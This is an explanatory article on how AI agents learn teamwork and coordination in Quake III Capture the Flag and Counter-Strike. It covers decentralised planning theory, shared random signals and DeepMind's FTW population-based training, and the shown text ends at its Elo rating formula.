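# Learned teamwork and communication in Capture the Flag and Counter-Strike

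## Capture the Flag and Counter-Strike as team problems

*Quake III Arena* (1999) and the *Counter-Strike* series are first-person shooters, in which each player controls one character in a three-dimensional map and sees only what that character could see. Both have team modes in which shooting is a means to another goal. In Quake's Capture the Flag, two teams try to steal each other's flags. In Counter-Strike, one team tries to blow up a target and the other tries to stop them. AI researchers use the two games to study how several programs, each with only its own view, can learn to win together.

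DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, did the best-known work on Capture the Flag with its FTW ("For The Win") agent. Work on Counter-Strike has come mostly from university groups and relies heavily on recordings of professional matches.

### The rules

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of Capture the Flag that DeepMind's agents played under. A match lasts five minutes, and the team with more captures wins. A player makes a capture by touching the flag in the opposing base to pick it up, carrying it home and running into their own team's flag. The capture counts only if their own flag is in its base at that moment.

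Players can also tag opponents from a distance. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears ("respawns") at their own base after a delay. The carrier's teammates can pick up the dropped flag, but if a player from the team that owns it touches it, it returns to its base immediately. When each team holds the other's flag, neither can score until one of them recovers its own flag.

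A Counter-Strike round sets five Terrorists against five Counter-Terrorists. In the format that *ESTA* (Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) describes, the round opens with 20 seconds in which players cannot move but can buy guns, armour and grenades with virtual money earned in earlier rounds. The Terrorists then have one minute and 55 seconds to plant a bomb at one of two marked sites. Planting starts a 40-second countdown. The Terrorists win if the bomb goes off or if they eliminate the opposing team. The Counter-Terrorists win by defusing the bomb or, if it has not been planted, by eliminating the Terrorists or letting the clock run out. A player who loses all 100 health points stays out until the next round.

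Those timings come from *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* (CS:GO), the 2012 version, which *Counter-Strike 2* replaced in 2023. Esports Wales's tournament rules for the newer game keep both timings, and the first team to win thirteen rounds wins the match.

### One moment in each game

In a Capture the Flag match with two players a side, set in a maze of rooms and corridors, a blue player has just grabbed the red flag and is running out of the red base. The player sees a stretch of corridor and a corner ahead. The on-screen display shows that red has taken the blue flag too, so running home will not be enough to score.

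The display does not show where the red thief is, whether the other red player is waiting around the corner, or what the blue teammate is doing. The teammate would probably help most by leaving the carrier and chasing the thief, since tagging the thief and touching the dropped flag would make the capture possible again. If the two blue players could talk, a message like "thief went left, I'm chasing" would resolve most of this uncertainty. DeepMind's agents had no way to send such a message. Each could learn about its teammate only by seeing the teammate or noticing that a flag had changed hands.

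In an example round of Counter-Strike on the map Mirage, the bomb is counting down at site A, and two Counter-Terrorists remain against two Terrorists. One Counter-Terrorist is in a passage that players call Connector, and the other is near their team's starting area. The player in Connector sees the mouth of the passage and part of the bombsite, and a small map in the corner of the screen shows the teammate's position. The two Terrorists are somewhere near the bomb, out of sight.

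Here a teammate can help through timing. If both Counter-Terrorists enter at the same moment from different sides, a Terrorist who turns to face one exposes their back to the other. If the first to enter draws fire, the second can shoot the distracted enemy, which players call trading. Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, counted two such patterns in professional play: flanking, where attackers approach from different directions, and spreading, where defenders each watch a different approach but stay close enough to regroup.

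Speech also matters, and callouts can be very short. "One, Stairs" tells a teammate where an enemy is, because everybody knows the map. In *X-Ego*, Wang, Hans and Ustun (2025) used 23 areas of the map Mirage whose names match players' callouts. To measure how much of the situation a computer can recover from a single view, they gave video models five seconds of one player's screen, with the corner map blacked out and all ten players alive. The models had to predict which areas held teammates and which held enemies. The best model got the full set of teammate areas right 18% of the time and the full set of enemy areas right just under 15% of the time.

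This scoring is harsh because one wrong area out of 23 makes the whole answer wrong, and a human player with the corner map would know far more about teammates. Still, even when trained on professional-level footage, the models usually could not reconstruct the round from one player's view.

### The basic learning terms

An *agent* is a program that receives observations from a game and chooses actions. If DeepMind's agent controls the blue flag carrier, it receives an 84-by-84-pixel image fifteen times a second and responds with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations so far into an action.

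The words "so far" are needed because each player sees only part of the game's true state, a condition called *partial observability*. When the current image shows only an empty corridor, a glimpse from ten seconds ago might reveal where the thief went, so a good policy needs some form of memory.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more *reward*, a number that tells the learner how well things are going. In the form Jaderberg and colleagues used, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

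$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the match, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many matches played with that policy. The discount $\gamma$, which they set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. At fifteen steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its full value, and one a minute away for about 0.01%.

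The obvious reward is victory, but this is a *sparse reward*, meaning feedback that arrives rarely, in this case once in 4,500 steps. The blue carrier might do everything right in the corridor, lose the match three minutes later, and receive only a negative signal. Jaderberg and colleagues found that agents trained on the match result alone learned nothing. The agents needed more frequent signals, which came from thirteen scoreboard events such as picking up a flag or tagging its carrier.

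Counter-Strike gives a result every minute or two, which helps, but many actions still precede each result. Xenopoulos and Silva logged an average of about 210 actions per professional round, mostly gunshots. Bomb plants and defusals made up less than 1% of the actions.

*Self-play* trains an agent in matches against, and beside, copies of itself. In the corridor scene, the carrier, the missing teammate and both red players would all run the same policy. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a backgammon program of the 1990s. Self-play automatically supplies opponents of matching strength, but in team games an agent may learn to rely on a partner that chooses actions exactly as it does.

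*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict what recorded human players did, so it doesn't need a reward. For the Mirage scene, the policy would learn from many similar situations how likely a professional in Connector was to wait, creep forward or run. Durst and colleagues state that playing like an expert is a different objective from playing to win. An imitator may copy a professional's position without the plan behind it, while a reinforcement learner may win in ways that human teammates cannot anticipate.

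### Why researchers chose these games

Li and colleagues sort multi-agent problems into competitive ones (one side's gain is the other's loss), cooperative ones (everybody shares a reward), and mixtures of the two. Team shooters are mixtures, because players compete with the other team and cooperate with their own at the same time. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag*, a plain-language account of the Quake work, adds that an agent must do both while coping with whatever playing styles the other players bring.

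Shooters also attract researchers because they are played in first person. StarCraft II and Dota 2, the strategy games in which AI systems beat professionals in the late 2010s, show the action from above. Research on real team sports mostly uses broadcast footage, which shows far more than any player sees. Wang, Hans and Ustun argue that a shooter comes closer to the situation of a person on a team, while the game software records exactly where everyone was. A researcher can therefore compare what a player could see with what was actually happening, which is very hard to do on a football pitch.

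Researchers can also run many matches easily, though this applies far more to Quake than to Counter-Strike. DeepMind ran 1,920 Quake matches in parallel, and each agent trained on roughly 450,000 of them. At five minutes a match, that is a little over four years of continuous play. Wang, Ustun and McGroarty (2025) noted in *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment* that Counter-Strike still lacked a fast simulator suited to learning, and they built a simplified one that runs a ten-player round at about sixteen times normal speed.

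Counter-Strike instead has recordings. The game server writes each match to a file, called a demo, from which anyone can replay the action. Leagues and players routinely publish demos so that others can check or rewatch a match, whereas tracking data from conventional sports is often private. Xenopoulos and Silva extracted 1,558 professional games from demos. The supply has grown since. *EgoCS-400K* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turned demos from more than 1,000 professional matches into over 10,000 hours of first-person video, covering 40,000 rounds from all ten players' viewpoints.

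DeepMind's Quake agents, by contrast, learned without human examples. Quake has therefore been the natural choice for studying reinforcement learning, and Counter-Strike for imitation. If findings from the two games differ, the training method may be as much the reason as the game.

### How the two games differ as tests

| | Capture the Flag, as DeepMind used it | Counter-Strike, standard match |
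|---|---|---|
| Team size | Two in training, one to four in tests | Five |
| After a defeat in combat | Return to base after a delay | Out for the rest of the round |
| Map | New layout from match to match | Fixed maps that players know well |
| Scoring | Captures add up over five minutes | One winner per round, first to thirteen |
| Carried over | Score and flag positions, throughout the match | Score and money, from round to round |

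In Capture the Flag, a tagged player loses time and ground but then respawns, returning the team to full strength. In Counter-Strike, a player killed after an early mistake stays out until the round ends, leaving four teammates to cover the gap against five opponents. This makes backing up a teammate more valuable, and the right division of work changes every time a player is killed.

DeepMind varied the Capture the Flag maps so that agents had to learn general strategies instead of memorising routes, and their success is evidence of skill in unfamiliar places. Durst and colleagues trained their Counter-Strike model on a single map, Dust II, reasoning that professionals practise the same maps for years. Good play by such a model might reflect little more than knowledge of Dust II. But fixed maps also allow shared place names and rehearsed plays, which are a large part of how human Counter-Strike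 teams coordinate. A team playing on random maps can agree on much less in advance.

Counter-Strike rounds are convenient for research because each has a clear winner, and players then return to their starting positions. But the rounds are not independent trials, because a team that lost the last round may have less money for weapons and may sensibly save it for the next one.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

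Theory can establish how hard a class of team problems is in the worst case, but not whether a particular game comes close to that difficulty. Large training experiments show how well a method can perform. Their most informative part is often the ablation, in which researchers remove one component and retrain to see what it contributed. Researchers can also test whether a trained agent's internal state contains particular information, such as whether a teammate holds the flag. A positive result shows that the information is present, but not that the agent acts on it.

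The basic test of communication is to compare a team whose agents have a message channel, which lets them send each other information separately from their actions in the game, with a team that has none. Models of recorded play can show how closely agents resemble people, but a model can closely resemble professionals and still lose to them. Simplified simulators run faster because they leave out details such as aiming, so a strategy that wins in one must still be tested in the full game.

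Matches with people are the most direct test of whether an agent can work with a stranger, though the samples are small. DeepMind's main tournament, for example, had 40 human players. AI squadmates in commercial games show what a studio can run in a released product, but without a controlled comparison they cannot show that a team plays better with one.

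## Why hidden information and rare rewards make team play hard to learn

The blue flag carrier who cannot see the teammate faces a problem that computer scientists had formalised by the early 2000s, as the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in those years, define it by these parts:

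- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the game at one moment
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$, the chance that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the $m$ agents take those actions
- observation probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_m \mid a_1, \dots, a_m, s')$, the chance that the agents then observe $o_1$ to $o_m$
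- a single reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ that the whole team shares
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps

A local policy specifies what one agent does after every possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent. Solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The agents can plan together for as long as they like before play starts, but during play each agent can use only its own observations.

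The model does not include an opponent with its own goals, so researchers either treat the other team as part of the environment or use game theory. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) takes the first approach.

### How hard the exact problem is

If a single agent sees the full state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time (a fixed power of the problem's size). If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this partial-view problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

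NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means as hard as anything in the class. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, whereas P is believed to differ from NP but this is unproved. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Team play is hard to learn partly because each agent has so many possible policies. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, count $|A_i|^{|\Omega_i|^T}$ local policies for each agent. With two actions and two possible observations, that is about four billion policies for a five-step game and about $10^{308}$ for a ten-step one.

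But a lone agent with a partial view has just as many policies, so the count does not explain why adding a teammate makes the problem harder. The proof does explain it, starting from a puzzle in which someone must fill an enormous grid with a few types of square tile, following rules about which types may sit next to each other. The question is whether this is possible. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a team game in which two squares are picked at random, each agent sees one of them, and each must name a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the answers conflict, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not touch.

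An agent that saw both squares could choose compatible tiles for them without planning ahead. Two agents that cannot confer need to agree on a complete legal tiling in advance, because each has to answer without seeing the other's square. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore the same as solving the tiling puzzle, which is NEXP-complete. The agents learn their squares one binary digit at a time, so even a game on a grid about a million squares on a side takes only 80 steps before they answer.

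### What the worst case leaves open

The NEXP result describes how effort grows across a whole family of problems, but few Quake maps resemble a tiling puzzle. Two flag carriers whose plans fit together badly usually lose only some time.

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for easier versions of the problem. Its complexity drops to NP-complete if neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the state or observations, and the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. If the team also has a single goal and every action carries the same penalty, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For example, two robots that must meet at a known landing craft can each take their own best route there.

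Shooters do not meet these conditions. A player who picks up a flag changes what the teammate should do, and even the combined views of a team leave opponents out of sight. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the team is rewarded only for reaching a goal. They also report a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that guaranteeing a nearly optimal solution is just as hard. These results don't rule out training a strong team, because nobody has to prove that the team is close to optimal.

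If agents can send messages without penalty, and the messages let every agent work out the full state, the team is in effect one player who sees everything, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. If sending messages reduces the team's reward, Goldman and Zilberstein find that the worst case is no easier than it is without communication.

### Credit over time and between teammates

Bernstein and colleagues assume the planner knows all the probabilities. A reinforcement learner has to discover them from rewards, so it faces the *credit assignment* problem of working out which actions led to a reward.

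Take the discount of 0.99 per step and the 4,500 steps of a Quake match. A reward for winning reaches the first action multiplied by

$$0.99^{4500} \approx 2 \times 10^{-20}.$$

Many training methods make an action more likely in proportion to an estimate of the discounted reward that follows it. The difference in discounted reward between a good opening move and a bad one would be too small to distinguish from the error in that estimate.

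A discount closer to 1 preserves more of the final reward, about 64% at 0.9999 per step. But the result also depends on everything the player does in the other 4,499 steps, and on everything the teammate and two opponents do. One win is therefore almost no evidence of whether turning left in the first second was wise, and averaging out the noise takes a very large number of matches. DeepMind addressed this with the scoreboard signals, which each agent weighted using internal rewards that evolved during training.

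A second difficulty is that a shared reward doesn't show which player earned it. If one blue player captures the flag while the other is stuck in a corner, both receive the same reward, so the learning rule reinforces standing in the corner as well as capturing the flag. Over many matches, training should come to favour the useful behaviour, but each additional teammate adds noise to the link between a player's actions and its reward.

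*Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods for dividing credit among teammates. One of them, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), compares an agent's action with the others it could have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same. Suppose the team's estimated chance of winning is 60% after the chosen actions, and would average 55% over the agent's alternatives. The agent then gets credit for the difference of five percentage points. Other methods, such as VDN and QMIX, learn a separate value for each agent and combine these into a value for the team. All of these methods depend on accurate estimates, which are hard to learn when rewards are rare.

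### Teammates who change while learning

Reinforcement learning works best when the same action in the same situation keeps leading to the same range of outcomes, but this stops being true when all the agents learn at once. Suppose the carrier learns that its teammate usually waits at home and plans its route around that, while the teammate learns to chase thieves. The carrier's experience is now out of date, and when the carrier adapts again, the teammate's experience becomes out of date too. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, and Sun and colleagues identify it as the main problem with letting each agent learn independently.

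The usual remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a network called a critic estimates future reward from the observations and actions of the whole team. Each policy receives only its own agent's observations, so the agents can play without the critic after training. Because the critic takes the teammates' actions as an input, it can distinguish changes in their behaviour from changes in the game.

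This helps agents learn, but it doesn't widen the range of behaviour they can produce in play. Chen and colleagues give the example of two cars at a junction, where exactly one should go and each should have priority half the time. If the cars decide independently, no pair of probabilities of going produces that pattern. They would need a shared signal, such as a traffic light.

### The value of a shared plan

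The missing signal hurts the team more when there is an opponent. Suppose two attackers each choose bombsite A or B, and the defence guards one site. The attackers win only if they both choose the unguarded site. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) presents the same game with three pennies.

If each attacker flips a separate coin, they choose the same site half the time, and that site is open half the time, so they win 1/4 of the rounds. No other independent choice guarantees more. Let the attackers go to A with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They win with probability $pq$ if the defence guards B, and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it guards A. A defence that knows their habits will hold them to the smaller of the two numbers, $g$. The square of the smaller number cannot exceed the product of both, so

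$$g^2 \le pq(1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q) \le \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}.$$

The last step holds because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. Therefore $g$ is at most 1/4.

Suppose the attackers instead share one secret coin, and both go to A on heads and to B on tails. They always arrive together, and their site is unguarded half the time whatever the defence does, so their chance of winning doubles to 1/2. They cannot do better, because a defence that flips its own coin guards their site half the time. If the defence overhears the result of the shared coin, it guards that site every time and the attackers' chance falls to 0. A team that suspects a leak should go back to separate coins.

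von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard name for the best that a team can guarantee with independent choices. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) summarises their main result: a *team-maxmin* strategy is always part of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. In the bombsite game, this equilibrium can trap a learner. When everyone is flipping fair coins, an attacker who switches to "always A" gains nothing, because the teammate still turns up only half the time. If both attackers switched together, their chance would rise to 1/2, at least until the defence noticed. A method that improves one agent at a time gets no hint that the joint change would pay.

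Farina also uses the game to show that it matters which side commits first. The attackers can guarantee only 1/4 if they must fix their separate probabilities first, but they can reach 1/2 if the defence must fix its probabilities first. In an ordinary two-player game of this kind, the two values would be equal, and many solution methods rely on that. They are also equal here if the attackers share a secret coin.

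A team that can communicate during play can do better than one that only shares a plan. Suppose one attacker, the scout, can see which site the defence has left open. If the scout can tell their partner privately, the team wins every time. Otherwise the partner has to guess, and the team wins half the time, no more than with a shared coin flip. Celli and Gatti make the general point in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) with a player they call a spy, who sees the adversary's moves. Adding a spy helps a team that can communicate during play, but not one that can only agree on plans beforehand.

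### How much correlation matters outside the example

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measured the loss from independent play by dividing what the team can guarantee with a shared plan by what it can guarantee without one. For $n$ players (including one adversary) with $m$ actions each, they proved that this ratio never exceeds $m^{n-2}$ and that some games reach this limit. With two attackers and two sites, the limit is 2, as in the example. With five attackers who must all choose the same site, the ratio reaches its limit of 16, because the guaranteed chance of winning is 1/2 with a shared plan and 1/32 without one.

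They then generated games with random payoffs, and the loss nearly disappeared. In three-player games the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even with five players. Real Counter-Strike probably lies between the worst case and these random games, so we can't infer the size of its loss from either. Sending two players to different sites is a mistake when the attack needs both, but a lone attacker is sometimes useful, and teammates who can see each other can correct a bad split halfway.

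The shared plan also tends to be easier to compute. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat a team as a single player who keeps forgetting things: when one teammate acts, this player "forgets" what only the other teammate knows. Their method represents the team's possible plans in a structure of size at most on the order of

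$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the game tree, $b$ is the largest number of actions available at any point, and $k$ measures the information gap between teammates. With three actions, the factor multiplying $|H|$ is 16 when $k$ is 1 and about four million when $k$ is 10. In their experiments the method was much faster than its rivals when the gap was small. A callout that tells everyone where the enemy is therefore does two things: it improves the team's decisions and it shrinks the planning problem.

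The method still needs the full game tree, which is far too large to write down for a shooter. Shooter agents would therefore have to learn any shared plan from play.

### Training agents to use a shared signal

Several groups have tried adding a shared random signal to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues draw a random vector at the start of each game and give it to every agent as an extra input. They prove that agents using such a signal can produce any joint behaviour that a central controller could, if there are enough different signals.

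The agents may also learn to ignore it, since the signal carries no information about the game. Chen and colleagues therefore train an additional network to guess the signal $z$ from the state $s$ and the team's joint action $a$, and add this loss to the training:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log U(z \mid s, a)],$$

where $U$ is the probability that the network gives to the true signal. The loss is low only when the agents' behaviour depends on the signal. They report that this consistently improved on existing methods in a multiplayer version of rock-paper-scissors and in a pursuit game, where the agents read the signal differently and so took different parts in the chase. Behaviour that reveals the signal might also help an opponent, however. In the bombsite game this does no harm, because the defence commits before it sees anything. In a long round, an early move could give the plan away.

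Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea on the two-site game, with a prize of 100. The team can guarantee 25 if its players choose independently and 50 if they share a coin flip. Agents trained by neural fictitious self-play, in which each player learns to beat the others' average past behaviour, came close to 25. Under a second method without signals, both attackers settled on one side, the adversary adapted, both attackers moved to the other side, and the cycle repeated. When Celli and colleagues added a signal with two equally likely values, the team came close to 50.

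They also made the sides unequal, with prizes of 100 and 50. Choosing a side with a fair shared coin then guarantees the team only 25 on average, because the adversary can concede the 50 side. The best plan is to choose the 50 side two times out of three, which guarantees an average of about 33 whatever the adversary does. Given three equally likely signals, the agents learned this plan, assigning two signals to the 50 side and one to the 100 side.

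In Leduc poker, a small poker variant where all players see each other's bets, agents without signals coordinated somewhat by reading the bets. Signals still improved their results but were less necessary. Teammates in a shooter can see each other only some of the time, which puts them between Leduc poker and games where players can't see each other's actions at all.

In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) let the agents learn how often each signal should occur. They first collect games from an easier version where teammates can see each other's moves. They then delete that information and train policies that depend on the signals to imitate the coordinated play. On two-site games with unequal prizes, their best version came close to the optimum, while neural fictitious self-play, QMIX and a version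 of Chen and colleagues' method all fell short. Cacciamani and colleagues suspect that the rare rewards gave some of the rival methods too little to learn from. If so, those methods failed at both credit assignment and coordination.

Their other test was a patrol game on a small grid, in which two guards have three moves to reach one of four sites and succeed only if both are at the site the opponent attacks. Guards who use a shared four-way signal can protect the right site one time in four, while guards who choose separately can guarantee only one in sixteen. The trained guards reached the best possible average reward, and maps of their movements showed that, for any given signal, both went to the same site.

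These games have a handful of moves instead of thousands, and agents don't need to aim or find a route. The results show that agents can learn to use a shared coin when a designer provides one, but they don't establish that agents in a shooter would come up with one themselves.

A team does not always need a special device, though. Farina notes that a common clock is enough if the players have agreed how to turn the time into a plan, and Goldman and Zilberstein describe robots that meet at one place in sunshine and at another in rain. Opponents can see the clock and the weather too, so the team must keep the rule secret. In Counter-Strike, human players can use the 20 seconds before each round to pick a site by voice. DeepMind's Quake agents could not do this, so any common plan had to come from their training and from events that both teammates could observe.

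## The training of the Quake III Capture the Flag agents

Jaderberg and colleagues described the training of DeepMind's Quake agents in a 2018 preprint, and *Science* published the final version in May 2019. They wanted agents that could play on any map with any teammate, so they never trained fixed pairs. Researchers call playing well with teammates one has never trained with *ad hoc team play*.

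Most of the method deals with two problems from the theory. The match result comes too late for an agent to learn much from it, and the other players keep changing as they learn.

### What each agent saw and did

Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel colour image fifteen times a second. The image included the display of team and flag status that human players also see. The agent had no map and no list of positions.

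The agent had 540 possible actions, each combining six choices. It could turn left or right at either of two speeds, or not turn (five options). It could look up, look down or do neither (three options). It could move left or right or do neither, and move forwards or backwards or do neither (three options each). It could also tag or not, and jump or not, which gives $5 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 540$ combinations. The game repeated the chosen action for four frames, until the next observation.

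The agents trained in two-against-two matches with no message channel. Each agent acted and learned from its own viewpoint, so DeepMind did not use a central critic, which would see the whole team's observations during training. Centralised training with decentralised execution has become the more common choice, and it dominated among the game agents that Li and colleagues reviewed.

A program built the indoor maps, which were mazes. It placed rectangular rooms on a grid 13 or 17 cells wide, filled the gaps with corridors, and removed dead ends. It then joined half of the layout to a reversed copy of that half, so that neither team had a better side. The program also rotated each finished map at random so that agents could not learn to navigate by the painted sky. For outdoor matches, DeepMind generated 1,000 hilly landscapes in advance and kept ten for testing.

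### Thirteen events and their weights

DeepMind turned the thirteen scoreboard events into rewards in two ways. Some of its comparison agents used Quake's own points, a hand-designed form of *reward shaping* (adding rewards for intermediate events). The FTW agents had a weight for each event, and these weights changed during training.

| Event, from one agent's viewpoint | Quake's points | Sign of the FTW weight |
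|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | 6 | + |
| My teammate captured the flag | 5 | + |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | 2 | + |
| I tagged an opponent who did not | 1 | + |
| I picked up the flag | 1 | + |
| I returned our flag | 1 | + |
| My teammate picked up the flag | 0 | + |
| My teammate returned our flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tagged me while I had the flag | 0 | − |
| An opponent tagged me while I did not | 0 | − |
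| The opponents captured our flag | 0 | − |
| The opponents picked up our flag | 0 | − |
| The opponents returned their flag | 0 | − |

Write $\rho_t$ for the event at step $t$. The agent's *internal reward* is then

$$r_t = \mathbf{w}(\rho_t),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a table of thirteen numbers. Each agent had its own table. At the start, DeepMind drew the size of the weights at random between 0.1 and 10, on a scale where a value between 0.1 and 1 was as likely as one between 1 and 10. Then it attached the signs shown above.

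In its plain-language account, DeepMind describes the agents as learning only from whether their team won each match. This is true of the process that adjusted the reward weights for game events, but the designers had chosen those events and decided which were good and which were bad. Each later adjustment changed a weight by 20%, which can never turn a reward into a penalty. So the agents did not have to discover that capturing a flag is good, and training determined how much a capture should count compared with, say, a tag.

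The internal reward also passed information between teammates. The network received its previous reward as an input, along with the image and its previous action, so a weight on "my teammate picked up the flag" gave an agent some information about its teammate even when the teammate was out of sight. This was weaker than a message channel because the teammate could not choose what to send.

### One event at both levels

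Training worked on two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy $\pi_p$ of agent $p$ to increase its discounted internal reward:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right].$$

At the outer level, an evolutionary process adjusted the weights $\mathbf{w}_p$ and the training settings $\boldsymbol{\phi}_p$ to increase the chance of winning:

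$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \boldsymbol{\phi}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}(\text{the team of agent } p \text{ wins})\right].$$

Both averages are over maps and the agent's teammates and opponents. The settings, usually called *hyperparameters*, include the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. The outer level evaluates a set of weights by the policy that inner-level training produces with them.

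For example, a blue agent might start with weights like Quake's own, 1 for the event "I picked up the flag" and 6 for a capture. It turns into the corridor towards the red base and reaches the flag five seconds, or 75 steps, later. At the turn, the pick-up is therefore worth $0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$. The inner level can learn from a reward of that size, and over many matches the agent turns into such corridors more often.

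If carrying the flag home takes another twenty seconds, the capture is 300 steps away when the agent picks up the flag. The capture reward of 6 is then discounted to $6 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.29$, well below the 1 for touching the flag. The agent still has a reason to run home, but most of its reward comes from reaching flags. Under these weights, it would collect more from ten failed raids than from a careful match with one capture. The inner level would not correct this because it never uses the match result.

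Suppose a second agent has a pick-up weight of 0.8 and a larger penalty for captures by the opponents. It learns to defend its base more often, and its teams win more matches. Because of these wins, the outer level copies this agent, including its weights, over a weaker one. The copy then continues training by reinforcement learning, with a raid counting for slightly less than before.

Early in training, the agents put a large reward weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled.

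The changes in the reward weights during training may be a curriculum that evolution produced, in which agents first learn to attack and then to defend. However, an agent's policy, reward weights and settings are copied together, so a reward weight can also spread because the agent that carried it had a good policy. Training new agents from scratch with the final reward weights would help separate the two explanations, but the published ablations do not include that run.

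### How the population evolved

DeepMind trained 30 agents at the same time using population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) had introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. The method runs many learners in parallel and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. DeepMind (2017) calls the copying step "exploit" and the alteration "explore". A setting such as the learning rate can therefore change during training, whereas an ordinary search looks for one value to use throughout.

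In Quake the process ran as follows:

1. From time to time, each agent was compared with another agent from the population.
2. If the comparison showed a large enough gap in strength, the weaker agent took over the stronger one's policy, reward weights and settings.
3. The program then altered the copied weights and settings, changing a value by 20% up or down with a probability of 5%.
4. The new copy played 1,000 matches before the program could alter it again, which gave it time to learn under its new weights.

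These changes are small. If the 5% chance applied to each weight separately, about half of all copies kept all thirteen weights unchanged ($0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$). Doubling a weight by mutation takes four upward changes in the same line of descent. The starting weights covered a hundredfold range, so some of the early change in the weights probably came from selection among the initial values.

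The population also supplied each agent's teammates and opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the well-known weakness of plain self-play as overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier versions. One remedy is to store old policies and schedule more matches against the difficult ones. DeepMind drew players only from the 30 agents currently in training. This varied the players each agent met, but if all 30 stopped using a tactic, they could forget how to defend against it without losing matches, because there were no stored opponents that still used it.

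### Matching players of similar strength

To set up a match, the program picked one agent $\pi_p$ at random and then drew three others. The probability of drawing agent $\pi$ was proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\mathbb{P}(\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi) - 0.5\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac16.$$

This is a bell curve centred on equal strength. Compared with an equally strong agent, one that $\pi_p$ would beat two times out of three was about 61% as likely to be drawn, and one that it would beat nine times out of ten was about one eighteenth as likely. Agents learn more from close matches, because a predictable result gives little information about which choices mattered.

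The program then divided the four agents into teams at random, so an opponent in one match could be a teammate in the next. It never drew the same agent twice for one match, so agents couldn't rely on having an exact copy of themselves as a partner. Recently copied agents were an exception in practice, since they would have behaved almost identically to the originals for a while.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits FTW into a common framework by giving every agent in the population the same probability of selection, $1/N$. This formula omits the preference for opponents and teammates of similar skill.

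### Rating a player from team results

Both matchmaking and copying required an estimate of each agent's strength, and the agents played only in teams. Jaderberg and colleagues extended the *Elo rating* from chess, a skill score whose differences predict win probability, by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{blue beats red}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\text{blue total} - \text{red total})/400}}.$$

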